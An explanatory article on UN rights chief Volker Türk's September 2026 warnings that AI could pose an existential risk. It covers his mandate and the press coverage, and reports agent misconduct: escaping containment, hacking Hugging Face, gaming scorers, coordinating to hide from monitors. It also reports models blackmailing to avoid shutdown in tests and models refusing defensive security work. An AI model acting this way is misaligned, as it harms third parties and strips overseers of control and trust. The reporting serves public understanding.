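# Volker Türk's September 2026 warnings that AI could pose an existential risk

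## The UN human rights chief and what the office can do

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, twice urged governments to bring advanced artificial intelligence under control. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council, a Geneva-based UN body of 47 elected states, that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and he called for international red lines. A week later, in an open letter to governments and AI developers, he described voluntary self-regulation as "nowhere near sufficient". Türk is the UN's most senior human rights official, but he cannot compel governments or companies to do what he asked.

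Türk uses terms from the AI safety debate, where they have fairly settled meanings. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and Türk placed China and the United States at the forefront, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news report on the letter. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools on its own to carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent given a faulty program can search the code, change it, run the tests and try again without anyone approving each step.

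An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Türk sometimes uses the term more loosely to include harms well short of extinction, as when he wrote in the letter of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that governments agree never to permit; The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) gives much the same definition. Unlike a safety standard, a red line forbids something no matter how carefully it is done. Self-regulation means safety rules that companies write for themselves and that no public authority enforces. Technology executives signed one such set of promises, the White House Accord, two weeks after Türk's letter. President Donald Trump called their commitment "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable,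 as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

### The mandate

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created Türk's post on 20 December 1993, six months after a world conference on human rights in Vienna. The founding text is resolution 48/141, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). Under it, the Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term, renewable once. The High Commissioner works "under the direction and authority of the Secretary-General".

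Nearly all of the High Commissioner's duties rely on persuasion. The High Commissioner must promote and protect all human rights, make recommendations to UN bodies, coordinate the UN's human rights work, report every year, and "engage in a dialogue with all Governments". The office gives a state advice and technical help only when that state asks. The broadest duty is to play "an active role" in removing obstacles to human rights and in preventing violations from continuing anywhere in the world, but it comes with no power to inspect, order or punish.

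States compromised on sovereignty in the same text. The High Commissioner must respect the "domestic jurisdiction of States", but the Assembly also recognised the protection of human rights as "a legitimate concern of the international community". High Commissioners rely on that second phrase when a government they have publicly criticised complains of interference.

Türk's letter of 14 September was meant for both governments and AI developers. The resolution explicitly gives him standing to address governments, but it does not mention companies. His standing to address developers rests on the general duty to prevent violations and on whatever weight the developers give to a senior UN official.

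### The office and the Council

Türk heads the Geneva-based Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the part of the UN's permanent staff that works on human rights. The office monitors, advises and publishes reports, which can be severe but do not oblige the state concerned to change anything. Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, issued a report that found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government denies persecuting Uyghurs and stands by its policies in Xinjiang, according to the Associated Press, in *UN human rights chief wins second term despite opposition* (2026).

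The office can do little more to companies than name them. Türk spoke on 7 September, and later that month the office was due to publish a list of businesses operating in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, as Reuters noted in *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). Investors, customers and governments may act on such a list, but the office cannot fine the businesses on it.

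The office can also bring people together, though AI developers can decline to take part. It was already holding such meetings on AI before September. On 8 July 2026 some 180 practitioners, officials and campaigners met at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, for a day on AI governance. Participants launched a joint project of B-Tech, OHCHR's programme on technology companies, and BSR, an organisation that advises businesses on sustainability. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the project aims to build human rights due diligence into the design of AI products. Such due diligence is a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights.

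The Human Rights Council is a separate body whose members are governments. Türk neither chairs it nor votes in it, but his staff run its secretariat. They keep the speakers' lists, edit draft resolutions and prepare the reports and panels that states request. *Peacocks & Procedure* (Last and Lee, 2026), a guide for new delegates by a British diplomat and a former Australian adviser, calls the Council "primarily a political forum that happens to work on human rights".

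The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in March 2006 to replace an older commission that had lost much of its credibility. The vote was 170 to 4. According to the UN record of the meeting, the United States voted against because the rules did too little to keep out governments with bad human rights records. The founding resolution, *Human Rights Council* (2006), gives Africa and Asia 13 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean 8, Western Europe and its associated states 7, and Eastern Europe 6. The Assembly elects members by secret ballot for three years, and by a two-thirds majority it can suspend a member that commits gross and systematic human rights violations. States without a seat may attend and speak as observers.

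The Council has more tools than the High Commissioner has alone:

- It reviews the record of every UN member state roughly every five years. The state under review decides which recommendations to accept.
- It appoints independent experts, many with the title of special rapporteur, to report on a country or a theme.
- It creates commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions, usually under three senior experts. One of them, on Sudan, presented its findings on the day of Türk's September speech.
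- It holds special sessions on urgent matters if 16 members, a third of the total, support the request. It had held 39 of these by the summer of 2026.

Sixteen governments could therefore put frontier AI before a special session, and a majority of the Council could order an inquiry into it. They could not make the result compulsory. "The decisions of the Council are not legally binding", according to its handbook (OHCHR, 2018). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, contrasts them with UN Security Council resolutions, which carry more weight. In July 2026 the General Assembly considered whether to make the Human Rights Council a principal UN organ, like the Security Council, and left its status unchanged. Last and Lee expect the next such review between 2036 and 2041.

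Neither Türk, nor his office, nor the Council can bind a state, fine a company or halt the training of a model. The closest any of them comes to making law is the Council's power, under the 2006 resolution, to recommend to the General Assembly "the further development of international law in the field of human rights". Governments would still have to negotiate and join a treaty, or pass national laws, to make a red line binding. Penalties for a company would then most likely come from a national regulator or court.

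### What a global update and an open letter count for

The speech of 7 September was a "global update", the High Commissioner's survey of human rights around the world, given at the Council's regular sessions. Türk had given others in February and June. The United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), the record of the opening meeting, lists the September speech under agenda item 2 as an "Oral update by the High Commissioner". It was therefore an official act within his duty to report, delivered to governments in formal session. Council members do not vote on an update, and a passage becomes the Council's own position only if a government drafts a resolution and wins a majority for it. Besides AI, this update covered Ukraine, executions in Iran, deaths in US immigration custody and other subjects.

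An open letter has even less formal standing. It is not part of any agenda, and nobody is required to reply. Where it addresses governments, its basis is the duty of dialogue in resolution 48/141. But a letter can address AI companies, which have no seat at the Council, more directly than a speech can, and it can be published faster. Türk's appeared two days after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay on slowing AI development, and Türk was able to respond to the essay.

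### Türk and the vote of July 2026

A High Commissioner has few formal powers and so depends heavily on personal authority and the support of governments. Türk is an Austrian lawyer with a doctorate in international law from the University of Vienna, and he has spent nearly all his career at the UN. According to his official UN biography, *Volker Türk*, he worked for the UN refugee agency in Malaysia, Kosovo, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Kuwait, and was its assistant high commissioner for protection from 2015 to 2019. He then moved to New York to work on strategy and policy for the Secretary-General, António Guterres. He became High Commissioner on 12 October 2022.

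That background led some to expect a cautious High Commissioner. But CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief*, a commentary from a global alliance of civil society groups, credits him with criticising powerful states: Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, Israel over Gaza, and the United States over deaths in immigration detention. Ken Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, was harsher about his record on China, telling the Associated Press that the "biggest stain" on Türk's reputation was his "utter abandonment of the Uyghurs". Türk's office responds that he has used both private talks and public statements in dealing with Beijing.

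In July 2026 Guterres, whose term ends in December, proposed Türk for four more years. The General Assembly considered the proposal on 24 July and voted three times (United Nations, *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*, 2026).

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: postpone the decision | 27 | 63 | 47 |
| Russia: extend Türk's term only to the end of 2026 | 19 | 71 | 52 |
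| Guterres: reappoint Türk until 11 October 2030 | 144 | 10 | 13 |

The ten votes against Türk came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Argentina, North Korea, Nicaragua, Trinidad and Tobago, and three Sahel countries under military rule: Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso. Another 26 states did not vote. Some of the objections concerned procedure. The US representative called the reappointment "classic UN cronyism", and the Russian delegate argued that the next Secretary-General should make the choice. Peru, which abstained, raised a similar concern. But Russia also accused Türk of bias, and the US, according to Ultes (2026) in *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker Türk*, objected to his "lecturing free, sovereign democracies". China voted in favour, as Brunnstrom (2026) reported in *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*. The two countries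 that matter most for frontier AI thus took opposite sides on Türk, who would write to them about it seven weeks later. China's vote is weak evidence of warmth towards him, since Sudan and Syria, both under active UN scrutiny, also voted for him.

Türk is the first High Commissioner to receive a second full term. Reuters called his second term "unprecedented", but two of his predecessors received shorter extensions. Mary Robinson, an early High Commissioner, stayed on for one extra year. Navi Pillay, a South African judge, received a second mandate of two years, from September 2012 to August 2014. Reuters' *U.N. rights chief to stay two more years; U.S., Syria aren't fans* reports that the Assembly approved it without a vote. Diplomats told the agency at the time that Washington had tried to block Pillay, largely over her criticism of Israel, and had settled for half the usual term. CIVICUS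 Lens says Robinson's extension was also short because of American resistance. In 2026, for the first time, the United States opposed a second term and got no concession on its length.

Türk had no reappointment at stake when he gave his speech and wrote his letter. He was in the last weeks of his first term, his second was already secure, and the 1993 resolution allows only one renewal.

The United States was not a member of the Council when Türk spoke. Its most recent term ended in 2024, according to Better World Campaign (2025), so when the Trump administration disengaged in 2025, alleging bias against Israel, the country gave up an observer's role in the debates rather than a seat. Ultes counts this as the second American departure from the Council.

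Funding gives the United States more direct influence over the office. Before the July vote, the US representative warned that his government would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding" if the Assembly went ahead. The United States already owed the UN nearly $4 billion in regular dues and peacekeeping contributions, according to the Associated Press. CIVICUS Lens reports that the withdrawal of US funding had forced OHCHR to cut staff.

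## The speech of 7 September 2026

Türk spoke in the Assembly Hall of the Palais des Nations on the first morning of the session. The UN Human Rights Council's programme (2026) allotted him 45 minutes and marked the update "presentation only", with a discussion of Sudan straight afterwards, so governments could not answer him in that slot. The fullest record is *HRC 63* (2026), a video of just under 31 minutes from the United Nations Office at Geneva (UNOG), with an automatic transcript. By a rough count, about 370 of some 3,650 words were about AI, which is a tenth of the speech, or perhaps three minutes. The true share is slightly smaller, because the transcript omits or garbles the parts he gave in languages other than English.

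Most of the rest of the speech concerned war, repression and inequality. Türk turned to AI after a long passage on armed conflicts and how to end them, and called it one of several "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" dangers to people's rights. He said that how such tools affect "our human nature, our human agency" would be a priority in the years ahead.

### The passage on AI

Türk began by telling the Council that everyone accepts that AI needs governing, "but where is the action?" He argued that delay helped only the big technology companies and their "owners and enablers". This criticized his audience as much as the industry, because the governments in the hall were the ones delaying.

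Türk then criticised the industry's leaders, saying that "a handful of men" had "almost unlimited power over AI" and that their talk of freedom came down to "little more than the freedom to exploit our data". He did not name them. He went on to welcome several attempts to limit that power, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "almost unlimited". He praised two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with "landmark steps" by the European Commission and South Korea. He described the Commission's steps as concerning the accountability of online platforms, so South Korea was the only country he credited by name with governing AI itself.

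Türk gave the warning directly after this praise, beginning with "However". He attributed to "industry insiders" the worry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", and said that he shared it. He hedged the claim twice, since a risk is already only a possibility and he said that AI "could" pose one. He did not identify the insiders or cite any assessment by his own office, whose expertise is in human rights law, not machine learning.

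Relying on insiders was a little awkward for Türk because moments earlier he had sounded sceptical of the industry's account of its own products, saying that "we are repeatedly told" of AI's "unimaginable computing capacity". A listener who shares that scepticism may suspect that insiders exaggerate AI's dangers for the same reason they exaggerate its abilities. But insiders know the systems best, and a warning that invites regulation can cost their employers money. Türk did not discuss these points.

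He gave two examples instead, saying that an AI system that breaks out of its test environment or "blackmails developers" to avoid being switched off is "too powerful". He did not link either example to a company. AFP's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026) linked the first to the news in July that OpenAI agents had escaped a controlled environment and broken into servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. Gizmodo's *UN Human Rights Chief Says a 'Handful of Men'* linked the second to tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The executive and company were fictional, so Türk's mention of "developers" makes the result sound closer to real life than it was.

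The Next Web treated the remark as a threshold for what AI should be capable of. A capability threshold suits the escape better than the blackmail. An agent needs considerable hacking skill to break out of a well-built test environment, but a fairly weak model can write a threatening email. The worry with blackmail is the model's tendency to do it, which might remain even if a limit on capabilities prevented escapes. If the remark is taken literally, Türk was also condemning models that companies had already released, including Claude Opus 4. He did not say what should happen to them.

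He went on to call for "an all-out effort" to put "cast iron guarantees" around the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". In his next sentence he said, more modestly, that he would write to AI companies in the coming days, urging them to take the steps within their control to "reduce risks". A reduced risk may still be large, and nothing Türk went on to propose would guarantee AI's safety or security.

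### What he asked for

Besides announcing the letter, Türk made four requests:

- **Red lines.** "At a minimum", countries "hosting AI" and those involved in its supply chains should agree on them. Hosting could refer to the countries where developers have their headquarters or to those where the data centres stand. The supply chain would bring in makers of advanced chips and of the machines that produce them.
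- **Independent verification.** This means checks on a developer's claims by someone the developer does not control. Türk did not say who should do the checking, or what they should check.
- **"Much stronger collaboration on security within the industry".** Security in this field usually means protecting models and computer systems against theft and intrusion, so rival companies would have to tell one another about weaknesses and attacks.
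- **Attention to AI's effects on people's rights.** Türk mentioned employment practices, "fundamental principles of democracy" and the environment. The verb he used was "consider", which makes this the least demanding of the four.

Only governments can agree on red lines with one another, while security cooperation is mostly up to companies. Governments could require verification by law, or companies could arrange it through contracts with outside testers. The Next Web judged that the four requests went further than most UN language on AI, and that verification was the part the industry had "most consistently resisted". The requests are far-reaching in principle, but Türk attached no terms to them, so a government could have endorsed all four without committing itself to anything.

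Earlier in the speech, while discussing Ukraine, he also backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. That demand was more specific than the four above, but he made it outside the passage on AI and did not link it to existential risk.

Towards the end of his remarks on AI, Türk told governments and companies to listen to the public. "Little wonder people are rejecting AI and even refusing to use it," he said, though he gave no figures. He presented human rights as "a way to navigate these difficult issues" and promised to look for solutions with everyone who wants technology to serve humanity "rather than the other way round". The automatic transcript breaks down at this point, but *UN* (Raja, 2026), an article from the advocacy group Third World Network, records that Türk said technology was no "magic wand" and moved on to the climate crisis.

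### What he left out

Türk gave no probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, and no timescale beyond "before it is too late". He called for red lines but did not propose any. Above all, he did not explain how AI might cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so nobody could judge from the speech alone whether the danger was real.

The format partly explains this. A global update covers dozens of countries, and most get a sentence or two. Türk gave the war in Sudan four sentences. But his listeners already had UN reports on Sudan, and a fact-finding mission was about to present another. When he spoke of extinction from AI, he cited only unnamed people in the industry.

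A spokeswoman for Türk's office said that failures involving powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to Farge's Reuters report on the speech, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*. She pointed to the "dangerous agent-training behaviours" in the Hugging Face incident, which she said suggested that the capabilities of frontier AI were advancing faster than the safeguards.

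Her examples describe a smaller danger than the speech did. A long power cut can kill many people, and damage to an election system can bring down a government, but countries recover from both, so neither is an existential risk in the strict sense. Türk's office may have understood "existential" in the loose sense of his later letter. Or she may have been offering nearer and more familiar consequences of the same underlying problem, which is that developers cannot reliably control what they build. Her remark about safeguards fits the second reading better. Neither she nor Türk set out the steps that lead from agents breaking into a software platform to the end of humanity, which are what skeptics most want to see.

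### How the claim changed in the press

The sentence about existential risk was a small part of the speech, but it became the headline in much of the world. Some outlets reproduced it accurately, including Euronews, where Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* kept both "could pose" and "risk". AFP also kept both in its headline, but opened its story with "existential threat to humanity" in quotation marks. The word in the UN transcript is "risk", and AFP quoted the sentence correctly later in the story.

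Two other outlets dropped the word "could". Nova News' *UN rights chief warns AI poses existential threat to humanity* also replaced "risk" with "threat". Jordan News' *UN* (2026) kept "risk" but attributed the statement to the United Nations as a whole. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) kept the wording but credited the "UN chief", a title that normally means the Secretary-General. These two attributions made the warning sound more official than it was, because Türk was speaking only for his own office.

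The UN's own news service also altered the claim. In the headline of Global Issues' *AI*, a reprint of the UN News story, Türk urged action before AI "becomes" an existential risk, and the first sentence added the condition "if left unchecked". Raja added the same condition. It is a reasonable guess at Türk's view, since he was asking for checks, but he did not state it. UN News also reported that he told the Council AI could become impossible to control without binding rules, independent oversight and clear limits. The transcript contains no such statement, and he never used the phrase "binding rules". The service also misquoted his request for closer cooperation on "security" as a request for closer cooperation on "safety". The two requests are different because companies can share information about hackers and still disagree about how to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

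The Next Web made a more consequential mistake when it reported that Türk had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and concluded that he had used his office's ability to name companies. The transcript contains no company names, and both Reuters and Gizmodo noted that he gave none. Naming companies is one of the few ways his office can put pressure on them, and Türk did not use it.

Reuters changed its emphasis over the day. Its first, short report opened with a warning that AI "could become powerful enough to threaten humanity". The later, fuller version, which included the spokeswoman's explanation, said in its opening sentence that the risks included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems.

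Some accounts of the speech did not lead with the existential risk. Gizmodo led with the "handful of men". UNOG's seven-minute edit for broadcasters, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, kept the handful of men, the cast-iron guarantees and the red lines but left out both the existential risk and the two alarming behaviours. The Order of Malta diplomatic mission's note on the morning, *Beginning of the 63th Human Rights Council* (2026), mentioned AI only as "disruptive technological change", in a list that also included wars, polarisation and the climate.

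### What he had said about AI before

Türk had warned about AI since his first months in the job, though mostly about risks other than existential ones. In February 2023 he was "deeply disturbed by the potential for harm" in recent advances, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, and he already spoke of human agency. A year later he emphasised present harm, telling an audience at Stanford University that the effects of advanced AI on human rights were "already being felt by vast numbers of people", according to Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024). In 2025 he told the Council that technology was "developing uncontrolled and at dizzying speed", according to UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk Global Update*.

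His language grew more dramatic in November 2025, at the UN's annual forum on business and human rights in Geneva. GMA News' *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* reported him saying that generative AI, which produces text and images, could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster". But he was thinking of what companies and politicians might do with it, and warned that exploiting the technology for "purely political or economic benefit" could "manipulate, distort and distract", and that human rights could be "the first casualty". UN News' *UN rights chief* reported that he also called in the speech for independent oversight to keep pace with innovation, an early and vaguer form of the demand for independent verification.

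Türk referred to the monster again in February 2026, in an interview at an AI summit in New Delhi. Sharma (2026), in *UN rights chief*, asked him what the biggest human rights risks from the rapid expansion of AI were. He named inequity first, because he wanted people everywhere to be able to use and develop these tools. He then named bias and discrimination, which he said developers build in when their data come from one part of the world or when only men do the work. He wanted companies to assess a product's effect on human rights when they design, launch and market it, and he compared this with the long testing of new medicines.

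Later in that interview he said "you develop something that you don't control anymore," which sounds much like the September warning. His example, however, was Myanmar, where users of social media had spread hatred against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. There, the effect of a product on a society had escaped control. In September he was talking about software that gets out of a test environment or resists being switched off, which is a different kind of failure and calls for different precautions. A human rights impact assessment might have identified the danger in Myanmar, but it would be a poor way to find out whether an agent can break into another company's servers.

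On 27 February, about ten days after the summit, Türk devoted a full paragraph of his speech to the Council to AI. He said that "AI is about power" and that a handful of companies "led by billionaires" controlled it. According to UNOG's *HRC61* (2026), he asked for more investment, more widely shared, in AI for the public good, and for human rights to be "hardwired" into the design and use of the technology, with states regulating its safety. He mentioned "serious risks" to the safety of children and adults, and the use of AI to shape decisions on the battlefield. He spoke of mass destruction in connection with nuclear weapons, not AI, calling the nuclear arms race one of the "real challenges" and deploring the lack of any binding limit on the American and Russian arsenals.

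In his June update, Türk barely mentioned AI. He raised it in connection with autonomous weapons and children's rights, and criticised the "staggering sums" that technology tycoons spend on lobbying (UNOG, *HRC 62*, 2026). He also joked that he wished someone would invent AI glasses that helped people see the humanity in each other. On 7 July, according to UNTV CH's *GENEVA / AI SAFETY ACCOUNTABILITY* (2026), he told the Global Dialogue in Geneva that AI was "about equality and accountability" and asked for human oversight in its design and use.

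None of these statements mentions human extinction. Raising it in September was a real change, most likely prompted by the Hugging Face incident. The news broke in July, his spokeswoman cited it, and one of his two examples matches it. The Next Web similarly wrote that, in the wider debate, the case for red lines had once been based on extrapolation and was now based partly on incident reports. Türk did not say what had changed his mind, and the concern was already common among people he might have been listening to.

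His demands changed along with his diagnosis. In February he wanted impact assessments and public investment, which are remedies for unfairness. In September he called for red lines, outside verification and security cooperation between companies, measures that people worried about losing control of AI usually propose. His politics stayed much the same. He spoke of a "handful of companies, led by billionaires" in February and a "handful of men" in September, and in both speeches he expected states to regulate and companies to act. He also kept his 2023 theme of human agency, and human rights remained his framework for everything else.

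In September Türk did not mention unequal access, which had come first on his list of risks in February, or bias in AI systems, which had been near the top. In February he had also told the Council that AI was helping to predict crises and to improve health care and education, but in September he did not credit it with any benefit.

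## The AI incidents behind the warning

Türk said two behaviours would make an AI system "too powerful". One had happened in the real world that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other, blackmail, had happened only in Anthropic's staged tests. The two cases are very different as evidence, and neither came close to a catastrophe.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July OpenAI began testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of one of the models. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Within three days, some were working together and running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

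OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Two of them are staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account, with details from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

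| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload an internal software service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the message board, and resumes hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
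| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

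Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some press reports wrongly said that all 1,200 attacked. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company said the figure of 700 was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions but did not count the agents, and it referred sometimes to a "swarm" and sometimes to a single agent. The 700 were copies of a few models, mostly one research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so they were not 700 independent systems that each chose to attack.

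The accounts differ a little on why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents could already produce the flags without solving the tasks but lacked a way to make the flags look honestly earned. They went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI added that the agents had misunderstood the scoring. The company's version did not include the check they were trying to fool, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

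Many agents also recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One, whose notes OpenAI published, called it "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and did not take part. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

### Damage and detection

The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and collected passwords and keys to other systems. But according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The agents also copied some private test data into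 a public dataset, and OpenAI says they got into four accounts on four publicly available services. They gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, though the company says its customers' data was not affected.

The agents appeared to show some restraint. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the 17,600 actions simply failed.

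Detection went much worse, at least at OpenAI. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion within days, using AI to sort through its security alerts. It then tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. Its staff switched to a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. About a week after the break-in, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. It had tools for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

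Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

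Much of what the public knows about why the agents acted as they did comes from an inquiry whose scope OpenAI set. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's own response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment, received more than a thousand transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism from David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said that such groups depend on a company's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard they can push. His objection supports Türk's call for independent verification, and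 the access OpenAI granted shows how much outsiders can learn even under a company's terms.

### Other companies' disclosures

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. The models had reached the internet without escaping the test environment. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment.

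The harm was again modest. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

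Anthropic argued that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. That is a fair account of how the incidents started, since a model in a hacking exercise has good reason to attack what it finds there, but it is less convincing for what came later. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only the unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

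The first search also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published two days after Türk's speech, added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

More disclosures followed in August:

- OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test because the fictional target shared the site's name. It also passed on findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the limits of a test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It had switched on internet access deliberately in that test, and it contained the activity about an hour after detecting it.
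- Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, reportedly altered another company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by The News, that the cause was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed.

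AFP called the Anthropic and Meta cases "similar" to OpenAI's, and they were similar for the victims. But only OpenAI's agents fit Türk's description of AI that "escapes its testing environment", because they defeated the controls meant to contain them. The Irregular cases show how an ordinary mistake in setting up a test can now lead to a break-in at a company unconnected to the test.

Another OpenAI case came to light just before Türk spoke. For about two months that year, agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of which gave tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted directions to a backup. Nolan reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had revealed it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI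 had sent the European Commission an incident report, which EU law may have required. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had long treated misalignment as mostly a research question, but that misalignment had begun that year to have "new types of real-world impact".

Two days after the speech, researchers had traced apparent OpenAI agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The list of known incidents therefore depends heavily on who has looked for them.

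### The blackmail tests

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and extended the work a month later in a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon. The researchers then counted how often the model threatened to expose him.

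The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options and placed the compromising secret where it would find it. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. The experiment tested whether a model would resort to blackmail at all, and most of the leading models in 2025 did.

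Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This makes the tests harder to dismiss as role-play, because one would expect the opposite if the model had merely been acting out an obvious story.

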